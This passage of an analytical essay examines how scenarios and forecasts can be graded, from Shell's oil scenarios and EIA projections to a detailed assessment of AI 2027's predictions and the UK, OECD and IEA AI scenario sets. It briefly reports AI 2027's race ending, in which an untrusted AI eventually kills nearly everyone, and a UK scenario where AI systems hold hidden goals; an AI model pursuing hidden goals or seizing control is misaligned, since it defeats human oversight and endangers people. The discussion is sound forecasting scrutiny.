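Wack's team could also examine decisions before the outcome was known. It wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, roughly the times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. Shell could then work out how much it would regret preparing for a crisis that did not come. An evaluator could check such a calculation within weeks, whatever later happened to the price of oil.

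### Studies of decisions and company results

Most scenario exercises leave less evidence than Shell's. Parson and colleagues found that most uses of scenarios in climate policy were only indirectly connected to decisions, for instance by influencing people's views of how serious climate change was. Such influence can be valuable, but it gives an evaluator no decision to examine.

Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by two management researchers, René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, as evidence that the practice works. The survey found that formal foresight efforts helped companies notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. But it recorded only what companies believed about their own efforts, and people who work on foresight have reason to think well of it. "Foresight" also includes much besides scenarios. Rohrbeck and a colleague later compared how well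 European firms prepared for the future in 2008 with their financial results in 2015, and the better-prepared firms did better. This design is stronger because the financial results came years after preparedness was measured, but well-managed firms may have both better foresight and higher profits.

Experiments avoid this problem, though their participants seldom have real money at stake. In the fishery experiment described earlier, people who used scenarios chose more robust strategies than people who used forecasts. No comparable experiment has randomly assigned scenario planning to real companies and followed their profits, and few companies would agree to take part.

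Popularity is even weaker evidence. In a survey by the consulting firm Bain, 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011. Shell has used scenarios for half a century, but Wilkinson and Kupers report that it nearly stopped at least three times and that its top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s. Some blamed the planners for not listening to the executives' concerns, and others blamed the scenarios for including too little about the energy business. Judged by whether it improves decisions, a scenario that its intended users ignore has failed, even if it turns out to be accurate.

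### Surprises after 1973

Shell's book says that the scenario team works to keep events from surprising the company. An exercise fails that standard if an important event occurs and the company had neither considered anything like it nor prepared for its effects. A sentence in an old scenario book counts as preparation only if someone changed a plan because of it.

The second oil shock, in 1979, is a harder case than the first. Shell and the magazine strategy+business both credit the scenarios with preparing the company for it. According to Jefferson, he had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, and only one other member of the scenario team supported him. A June 1978 scenario book mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. But he writes that Wack and Ted Newland, the two most senior planners, failed to take due notice of the risks in the Middle East and did not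 prepare soon enough for the later collapse in oil prices. Jefferson's account has the same bias he finds in others, since he is describing a hunch that came true. But he does offer some evidence of preparation elsewhere in the company. In November 1979, Shell's European planners issued a scenario in which the oil price rose sharply and then fell, and he says he used it in 1981 to argue successfully against expanding refineries.

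Shell also missed the boom in American shale oil and gas. In a 2013 Shell video, Napier Collyns, a member of the scenario team from 1972 to 1986, says that ten or fifteen years earlier people "weren't really thinking" of the ways companies have since developed oil and gas. In 2008 Shell had published two scenarios together with three "hard truths" about energy, one of which was that supply would struggle to keep up with demand. This was a forecast, because it was meant to hold in both scenarios. Between 2014 and 2016 the oil price fell by about three-quarters, largely because shale helped supply outpace demand.

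### Counting hits and misses by the same rule

In its book, Shell says that its scenarios were "never absolute predictions or forecasts". It also lists events it says the scenarios prepared it for, including the oil shocks, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring of 2011. It says that a review published in late 2010 had pointed to the conditions behind the Arab revolts, such as resentment and youth unemployment, but not to when the revolts would happen. Judging that claim would require knowing how many countries had the same conditions but no revolt.

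A list of scenarios that resembled later events is easy to compile. Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term scenarios by 2013. At only two scenarios per round, that would be 68 scenarios. If each had an independent 5% chance of resembling some important later event, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^68, or about 97%. A company with no foresight could therefore expect at least one apparent success.

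People tend to forget the scenarios that did not happen. In 1977 one of Shell's scenarios was "Carter Miracle", in which President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restored confidence in the economy. In its scenario book of January 1976, Shell expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990, but its worldwide share has never reached a fifth. The same book contained a "nuclear disappointment" case, so Shell could claim a success by citing that case instead. Shell's planners seldom receive credit for what they got right about solar power. In 1977 they thought solar panels were the most likely challenger to coal and nuclear power outside oil, expected their cost to fall steeply, and thought they would have little effect before the first decades of this century.

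Developers can consistently treat outcomes as irrelevant, in which case "Carter Miracle" does not count against Shell and the oil shock does not count in its favour. They can also consistently treat outcomes as relevant, if they apply the same test to every scenario they published. They would have to choose the test in advance, because a loose one, such as "a crisis in the Middle East", will produce many hits, while one that requires the right year and price will produce almost none. A developer who wants credit only for preparing people should count decisions, including the reactor, instead of events.

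The US Energy Information Administration says that the projections in its Annual Energy Outlook are not predictions, yet it has regularly published a retrospective review comparing its old reference cases, which generally assume existing laws, with what happened. The review gives the average size of the errors for quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales, and how often the projections were too high, so readers can see whether the errors usually run in the same direction. Some of these errors are scenario deviation, because Congress changes laws, as it did with the wind tax credit. The review does not separate them from the model's own errors.

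Those records are also useful for projections of years still to come. In 2017 Lynn Kaack, Granger Morgan and two colleagues used the EIA's past errors to put probability ranges around its new projections. These ranges described the uncertainty better than the alternative scenarios the agency had published for that purpose. A developer who declines to predict can still publish such a record, which takes little effort and includes the misses as well as the hits.

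### What people learn from a set of scenarios

O'Neill and Nakicenovic (2008), in *Learning from global emissions scenarios*, examined six exercises and assessments, including the IPCC's scenarios of 2000, to see what people had learned from each set of scenarios as a whole. They concluded that the modelling teams had probably benefited a good deal, but that learning from the sets had been limited. The criticism applied partly to Nakicenovic's own work, since he had led the IPCC's team.

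The exercises often confirmed what researchers already knew and added numbers to it. In one, 19 models showed that cutting methane and other gases along with carbon dioxide made climate policy cheaper, as expected, and that it lowered the carbon price needed in 2025 by 15 to 70%. In another, nine teams produced 76 scenarios in which governments stabilised carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In the scenarios that reached the lowest level, emissions fell by 20% within a few decades. The teams had not tried other timings, so nobody could say whether emissions *had* to fall that early, which a minister would want to know before setting a deadline.

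Users also drew lessons that the developers had not intended. None of the six scenarios in the IPCC's 1992 set was marked as the most likely, but most users took one as business as usual and ignored the rest. Many users of the 2000 set assumed that its range covered the full uncertainty, though O'Neill and Nakicenovic acknowledge that nobody had examined whether it did.

They offer several reasons why exercises go unassessed. Teams usually take part voluntarily, and a thorough comparison might make some of their models look bad. Money and time run out once the scenarios are produced, and everyone assumes that the remaining work will be done in a later assessment. Researchers who could judge the results may come from other disciplines, and the modellers may not trust them.

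Parson and colleagues describe similar disappointments. An American assessment of climate impacts between 1997 and 2002 proposed a new method for building social and economic scenarios, but its teams used the method too little to show whether it worked. In the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of the world's ecosystems, four quite different scenarios had similar effects, and nobody explained why. The similarity would be an important discovery if some effects occur whatever governments do, but a fault if the models were insensitive to the differences between the scenarios.

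Developers can test learning more easily than their usual reports suggest, by writing down what participants believe before an exercise and asking again afterwards, as the researchers did in the transport workshops. The exercise fails if those beliefs haven't changed, or if its main findings are assumptions the developers built into it. People can also learn false things, as Tetlock's experts did about Quebec.

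### Paths towards a goal

The developers of a net-zero path were wrong if the path was infeasible, meaning that it could not have reached the goal even if everyone had done what it required. A government's departure from the path does not prove the developers wrong.

A path that was feasible when a scenario was published can also become infeasible later. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a scenario brings this down to zero in a straight line over 25 years. Emissions must then fall by 1.6 billion tonnes a year, and the total released is 500 billion. If emissions instead stay at 40 billion for the first five years, only 300 billion of that total is left. To stay within it, emissions must then fall to zero in 15 years, or by about 2.7 billion tonnes a year. That may be impossible even if the original cuts were feasible, so critics who call an old path infeasible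 need to say what date they are judging it from.

They also need to say what kind of feasibility they mean. Shell describes the energy system in its Horizon scenario as technically possible today but "not necessarily plausible". Evidence that no government would build so fast is therefore no objection to Horizon as Shell presents it, though it would be a strong one if Shell offered the scenario as a plan.

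Hughes and colleagues think that many low-carbon scenarios are weak in this second sense. Their developers fix the emissions target in advance, which can create an "illusion of inevitability" and draw attention away from the first few steps. They treat policy as something governments can change whenever they like, although voters, companies and earlier policies limit what a government can do. Even so, Hughes and colleagues credit such studies with helping to persuade Britain to adopt carbon targets and later tighten them, so a scenario can influence decisions without showing who will carry them out.

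Past experience is only a rough guide to what is feasible. If analysts in 2010 had ruled out any path on which solar power grew faster than the industry expected, they would have ruled out what happened. O'Neill and Nakicenovic suggest asking modelling teams for the lowest emissions that seem barely feasible, and then how much that minimum rises if governments delay action.

Hughes and colleagues want developers to name the people and organisations that must act, and explain why they would. This would also make a normative scenario easier to test. For example, a path to 2050 might need a grid company to start building power lines by 2030. If the company has the money and permits but cannot find enough engineers, the developers will learn something about the path's feasibility twenty years before its end date.

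## Is AI 2027 a scenario or a forecast, and how should it be graded?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI overtakes people at every task by the end of 2027. They called it a scenario but left out the usual disclaimer that it isn't a prediction. *AI 2027* describes the story as their "best guess" and states that their goal "is predictive accuracy". They made it concrete partly so that people could work out years later who had been right. It is therefore a modal scenario, and they can't use the defence that the IEA, Shell and the IPCC rely on, that their scenarios were never meant to predict. They can still argue about exactly what they predicted.

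### The story and how firmly the authors hold it

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI systems to do AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In January 2027 a newer system, Agent-2, triples the pace. China steals Agent-2, and OpenBrain's later systems take over programming and then research. Each system speeds up work on the next, a feedback loop that AI researchers call an intelligence explosion.

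The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on with a system it cannot trust, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes time to build safer systems, and a small group of people stays in charge. The authors wrote the race ending first and say they were not aiming for any particular result. They then steered the slowdown ending towards a good outcome and found it harder to write. So the race ending is part of their best guess, while the slowdown ending is closer to a normative scenario. A critic of the slowdown ending should ask whether it could happen, since the authors never said they expected it to.

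AI 2027 also has separate forecasts of dates, the speed of the takeoff (the stretch from automated programming to superhuman AI), computing power, AI systems' goals and security. These show how confident its authors are in different parts of the story. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends, and they call that part much better grounded than the rest. In the scenario's 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing every human at everything. They call this one-year takeoff roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

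Some details in AI 2027 are only illustrations. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are "not at all confident" about the type of military contract OpenBrain signs and that they picked one to be concrete. Other footnotes contain forecasts that anyone can check, such as a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs.

### The likeliest year and the median year

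The authors chose 2027 because it was their *mode*, the single year they thought likeliest for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. Their *medians* were later. A median is the date by which half of the probability has accumulated. In an invented example, a forecaster might hold these views:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
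|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 16% | 41% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and at most a 10% chance in any later year, and her median is 2029. Her mode, the most likely year, is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive then. Her median is later than her mode because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it.

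The most likely story can also end earlier than the most likely date. Suppose AI has to pass through four stages, each with a 70% chance of taking six months and a 30% chance of taking eighteen. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will produce a story that lasts 24 months. This is the most likely single path, with a probability of 0.7^4, or 24%. But there are four ways for exactly one stage to run late, each with a probability of about 10%, so the chance of finishing in 36 months is 41%.

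Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their story in a similar way, one period after another, then threw out the draft and did it again. Their separate forecasts are therefore a better source for dates than the story, which may not place each event in the year they thought most likely.

Critics also complain that too many things have to go right for the story to happen. They are right about the story as a whole, since a long chain of steps is unlikely to hold even if each step is likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted that detail makes a story less likely to be true. He said the team had tried to make the story as plausible as that level of detail allowed, because a specific hypothesis can be useful even if improbable.

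This is a reasonable answer, partly because much of the detail could be wrong without affecting the main claim. For example, AI could surpass people in 2027 without China stealing anything. The complaint is stronger against the feedback loop, where each stage depends on the one before it. If AI systems become excellent programmers but remain poor at choosing which experiments to run, the later stages do not follow.

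### The dispute over the title

Lifland told AXRP that the story's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, all the authors' medians were later than 2027. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Some press coverage presented AI 2027 as a forecast. The New York Times ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note at the top of the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that they did not know exactly when AGI would come. They published a longer correction in January 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying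 How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, they objected to press reports about their changing dates and said they had never been confident of 2027.

AI 2027 states in its first footnote that the story shows something like its authors' mode, so they are right about what they claimed. But its title consists of a subject and a year, and most people who hear it never read the footnote. The authors could easily have prevented the misreading, so they share responsibility for it. That doesn't entitle a critic to grade them as if they had been certain of 2027.

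Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation where one of the authors used to work, predicted that readers would call the story too fast. That prediction doesn't answer the objection, which can mean two things. If it means the story is faster than the authors' medians, the authors agree. If it means they gave 2027 much too high a probability, that is a real disagreement, and later events will provide some evidence about it.

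In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic who thought the AI 2027 authors were "way off" predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully" improving itself. "Meaningfully" will be hard to judge, but publishing a rival prediction is more useful than complaining about AI 2027's title.

### How the authors graded 2025

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared the story's 2025 predictions with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on the quantities it could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

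For a test score, the simplest way to work out the pace is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% at the start, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. When a predicted level is reached late, an evaluator can compare the times instead. In the story, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, a third of the predicted pace.

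| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the evaluator averages the results. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The group first averaged within categories, such as revenue or test scores, and then across them, which gave 58–66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The group preferred the method that gave it the worse grade, arguing that computing power was never the main uncertainty. That counts in its favour, though it would have been better to choose the method before the results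 came in.

A percentage of the predicted pace can also sound closer to the prediction than it is. Suppose the scenario has some ability doubling every four months, so that it grows 64-fold in two years. At 75% of that pace, the ability doubles only four and a half times and grows about 23-fold, reaching little more than a third of the predicted level.

Two of the grades were awkward for a different reason. One was for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts cited its grade of 17% and argued that the overall 65% depended on measures far removed from what AI can really do. One of the graders replied that the grade was low mostly because the group had changed its estimate of the starting point. The group wrote the story before METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an experiment in which experienced programmers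 took longer with AI tools than without them. The group later concluded that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year.

The other awkward grade concerned METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central path from the team's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on a graph the team had shared, because the graph contained an error. The 104% figure is more informative about the model, but 66% is the fair grade for what the team told the public.

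The group also checked the story's text and found most of it on track. Some of those successes were weak evidence of foresight. For example, the graders admitted that a passage on how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Other passages cannot be graded yet. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can check a claim that a model has the right goals until something goes badly wrong.

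### What a slower pace implies

The group used the 65% to revise its dates. In the story, the takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends at about 32 months. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

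This calculation assumes that the world is following the same path at a different speed. Kokotajlo checks that assumption before adjusting the dates by asking whether things are roughly on track or going in another direction. But he doesn't say how slow progress must be before it counts as the wrong direction. Without such a threshold, the scenario could be judged on track at 50%, 30% or 10% of its original pace, and each year of delay would only change the percentage.

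Pace also can't be measured for events that are not steps on a trend. In AI 2027, China's leaders begin in mid-2026 to merge the country's AI research into one national effort and build a vast computing centre beside a nuclear power plant. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that this had apparently not happened. It also judged that the leading companies' security was worse than in the scenario. But the scenario's estimate that China's best models would trail America's by about six months was close to the seven months found by one analysis.

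In the same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his summary figure. Part of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the new grade also left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including SWE-bench Verified, where the result had been poor, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

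Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not when grading what AI 2027 predicted in April 2025, because a prediction that missed in 2025 is still a miss in 2026. The authors called public awareness of AI their biggest error and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it. They may have, but the choice was theirs, and a forecaster who replaces a measure after missing on it should report both results.

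### How the dates moved

The authors became more cautious during 2025 and then more bullish during 2026. Their forecasts use several milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI system so useful for programming that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give it up. A later milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would rather rely on AI systems alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

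| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The most abrupt change followed in November, after METR published a report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In August, even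 their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

If METR is right, that model failed badly, and in the opposite direction from what most critics had feared. The team still used it again, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and got a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Adding a condition about the speed-up in May made the date later, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team says it could not reach strong conclusions about why its model had been wrong, so the extrapolated dates deserve at least as much weight as the February date.

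METR may also be wrong. It would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end AI 2027 would no longer be ahead. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence from the published report. METR's estimate also relies on scores from well-defined tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. In the internal OpenAI and Google data he cites, the length of tasks AI could handle grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 path implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and METR were mostly measuring different companies.

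*Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter as thezvi, argued that the team had moved in the right direction but too far. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that most of the evidence had been available for months. He also wrote that what matters is what happens next, not past failures of prediction. That is good advice for someone deciding how to prepare, but less helpful for someone deciding whose forecasts to believe, because there is little besides past forecasts to judge by.

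### titotal's objections to the model

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of the original dates. It focused on the model that Lifland and others had built to forecast when AI would become a superhuman programmer. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons, and in many of its simulations each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

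A curve like that reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and all the doublings together take

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On the model's curve, an AI system that could manage only a fifteen-second task today would reach infinitely long tasks in the same 45 months as one that could already manage an hour. titotal argued that the team had not sufficiently justified such a strong assumption, and that the curve did not fit the historical data well. He also found that the graph the team had shared did not show its model's output.

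Lifland accepted some of these points and corrected the model, but he disagreed that the exercise was worthless, because he thought a rough model with uncertain inputs could still improve on unaided guesses. The AI Futures Project reports that the model's median date for a superhuman programmer was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he had not found.

titotal's objections would stand even if AI surpassed every programmer next year. Equally, a bad model doesn't show that AI will arrive late, and some of titotal's readers may have taken more comfort from his critique than it offered. His work bears on how much the model's date should have moved anyone in 2025, which a careful reader could judge at the time without waiting for the outcome.

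### The record of the 2021 story

The authors' supporters often cite an earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The authors themselves say it got many things wrong but was "surprisingly successful" overall. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to reason step by step in words, companies to spend more computing power on running models as well as training them, and the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips. He also foresaw training runs costing $100 million.

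Alexander's announcement of the new scenario lists some of the misses. The chip restrictions and an AI system that could play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a high level both came in 2022, earlier than in the story. The wave of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo expected did not happen.

The 2021 story is better evidence than Shell's list of successes from dozens of scenarios, because Kokotajlo wrote a single story and anyone can check all of it. But readers know about it largely because it did well. If fifty people had written such stories in 2021, someone would probably be citing the best one now. Some of the predictions may also have been easier than they look, since people who followed AI closely in 2021 already expected larger models and rising costs. A fair test would compare the story with what other well-informed people expected that year, but hardly any of them wrote down their expectations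 in comparable detail.

Kokotajlo's record is also a poor guide to the most important part of AI 2027, the takeoff. His 2021 story stopped at 2026, before AI took over its own development, so it contains no takeoff to check. It does give some reason to trust his judgement about trends, and so his predictions for 2025 and 2026.

### Which defences remain

The authors said they were trying to predict, so they cannot excuse a miss by saying that AI 2027 was only a scenario. They can say that 2027 was only their most likely year, in which case a miss that year would be mild evidence against them. That defence weakens with each further year, faster for some forecasters than for others. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put a 90% chance on an automated coder by April 2030, so he will have missed badly if none has arrived by then. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, so a long delay could discredit Kokotajlo's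 forecast decades before Lifland's.

The authors also cannot blame governments for a miss in the original story, because policy is part of the plot, which includes Chinese nationalisation, American officials inside OpenBrain, and an ending in which the company slows down. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and that some of its members had assumed they did not. It said its forecasts would from then on apply only if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, and it edited its supporting documents to match.

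That condition makes the later forecasts conditional projections. If companies or governments pause AI development in 2027, the authors can fairly say that the condition behind their 2026 dates was not met. But they cannot apply the new condition to April 2025, because forecasters, like epidemic modellers, have to decide what counts as an assumption before seeing the results.

The AI 2027 team may also be tempted to say that its warnings prevented the outcome it described. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they hope the story does not come true, and by November 2026 the team was calling for a pause. If a pause happens, that excuse will need the same evidence as any other claim that a scenario prevented its own outcome.

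Several predictions in AI 2027 can be checked well before anyone can judge the takeoff. For the end of 2026, the scenario gives the leading company $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, with AI speeding up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9. The authors' central path puts the time horizon at about three working weeks at an 80% success rate. They expect that even these results will not settle whether the takeoff will start in 2027.

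Whether the takeoff happens will provide less evidence about the authors than its importance suggests. In November 2026 they put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If it does, the odds that the most confident author was a better forecaster than the least confident rise by a factor of 65/35, or about 1.9. If it does not, those odds fall by the same factor.

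## Can AI scenario sets that disclaim prediction be tested?

AI 2027 was presented as an attempt at prediction, but most governments and companies that publish AI scenarios say theirs are not predictions. Many of these scenarios end in 2030, so an evaluator could grade them sooner than climate scenarios for 2100. Whether she can grade them at all depends on how the scenario developers wrote them.

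### What the developers claim

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help officials see how a policy would fare in different futures. The report scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems have hidden goals. The office says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the report's scope.

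*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress and use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, trial scales that compare AI with human abilities. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That review describes everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible by 2030.

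The IEA's scenario set covers one quantity, the electricity used by data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The agency introduced four cases in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* and summarised them in *Energy demand from AI*. The Base Case is its central projection. In Lift-Off, people adopt AI faster and builders overcome shortages. In Headwinds, adoption falls short of expectations and local obstacles delay construction. In High Efficiency, demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but the equipment and software use less power.

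Shell built its 2025 scenario set around AI. It added Surge, a scenario of AI-driven growth, and reworked the other two scenarios for a world that uses AI.

| Set | Scenarios | Runs to | What an evaluator could measure | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 5 | 2030, with notes on 2040 | Six scores from 1 to 5 | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 4 | 2030 | AI abilities on the OECD's scales | None |
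| International AI Safety Report | A range | 2030 | AI abilities | None |
| IEA | 4 | 2035 | Electricity use | None |
| Shell | 3 | 2100 | Energy use, emissions, warming | None |

The sets also differ in how much warning they give. The British office suggests using its scenarios for early warning, but it defines the two ends of each scale in words, so officials have no threshold to watch for. The IEA comes closer in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), where it lists the shortages that hold back data centres and estimates how long each will last.

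### Futures outside the sets

The British set excludes a standstill in AI capability. Even its lowest capability score describes AI that is "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026, so if AI in 2030 were no better than today's, all five scenarios would be wrong about capability. That outcome would fall within the OECD's set, which includes a stall. The two bodies published their sets about four months apart and apparently disagreed about whether a standstill was worth planning for.

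A very early breakthrough would also fall outside the British set. In Take-Off, the most capable AI arrives from 2029. The AI 2027 team gives AI of roughly this kind about an even chance of arriving before 2028. The office could fairly reply that Take-Off described such a world but dated it too late. A ministry that had prepared for Take-Off would be better off than one that had not, but would have had less time than it expected.

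The office's analysts made a bolder claim when they developed its first set in 2023, because they ruled out some combinations of outcomes. They started with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. They removed 19 that they judged implausible or incoherent, and experts voted for the final five from the remaining 13. An evaluator should focus on the 19 rejected combinations. If one of them occurs, the analysts were wrong about which developments can go together. The same is not true of the eight that survived but lost the vote, because the analysts had not ruled them out.

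The 2026 set has a similar gap. The office generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to wider use, but it admits that law, cost or distrust could keep adoption low even if capability is high. It also writes that the real future will include elements of every scenario and could move from one to another. If any mixture counts, the set covers a world with Take-Off's capability and Slow Burn's adoption, which contradicts the office's admission of a gap.

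Outcomes are less likely to fall outside the OECD's set, because its scenarios cover every pace of AI progress from a stall to an acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues could still be wrong about the details. For example, AI in 2030 might be able to do far more than they describe in their fastest scenario.

Shell has no scenario built around an AI bust, but its near-term energy figures are easier to prove wrong. In all three scenarios of its 2026 edition, coal use peaks before 2030 and trade in liquefied natural gas follows a similar path to about 550 million tonnes a year by the end of the decade. If the trade reaches only 450 million tonnes, perhaps because of the damage to Qatar's gas industry during the Hormuz crisis, all three scenarios will have missed by a similar amount.

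Surge is hard to test because an evaluator would need to know how much growth came from AI. The IEA, using estimates from the OECD, calculated that AI might raise world economic output in 2035 by 1.3 to 3.8% and energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6%. A change in energy policy or an ordinary recession could easily hide an effect of that size.

### Too early for most of the scenarios

As of late 2026, the evidence on AI capabilities is not enough to rule out any of the British scenarios. The office cites METR's estimate that AI's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, had reached 12 hours by February 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. That could be the start of Take-Off, but two more years of rapid progress would also fit Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which progress slows, because the slowdown comes after 2028.

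Developments since the OECD paper appeared in February 2026 have probably refuted its stalled scenario if "stalled" means that AI in 2030 is no better than it was at publication. If it means that progress stops at some point before 2030, they have not refuted it.

An evaluator can learn more from the British office's general findings, because several are forecasts. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword that the scenarios "are not predictions", but soon afterwards calls it "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030". The office also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which conflicts with Open Frontier, a scenario in which many companies and countries compete at that level. Although the office declined to estimate likelihoods, it evidently considers Open Frontier less likely than a future in which the market stays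 concentrated.

### One year of the IEA's cases

In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that data centres had used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030 in the Base Case. A year later it estimated their 2025 use at 485 TWh. The IEA described this 17% growth as "in line with IEA projections" in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

To get from 415 to 945 TWh in six years, consumption would have to grow by 14.7% a year. At that steady rate, it would have reached 476 TWh in 2025. The IEA later estimated 485 TWh, only 9 TWh, or 2%, higher. Extending the previous five years' average growth of 12% would have given 465 TWh, which is 20 TWh too low. But repeating 2024's growth of about 16% would have given 481 TWh, which is closer than the steady path. One year is not enough to show that the IEA's model is better than a simple trend.

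The comparison is also weaker than it looks because nobody measured the 485 TWh directly. The IEA estimated it with much the same method that it uses for projections. It starts from shipments of servers, the computers in data centres, and calculates the average power that each server draws as

(*P*max − *P*idle) × *u* + *P*idle

Here *P*max is the server's highest power draw, *P*idle is its draw when it is doing no useful work, and *u* is the share of its capacity in use. The IEA then adds power for cooling and other equipment.

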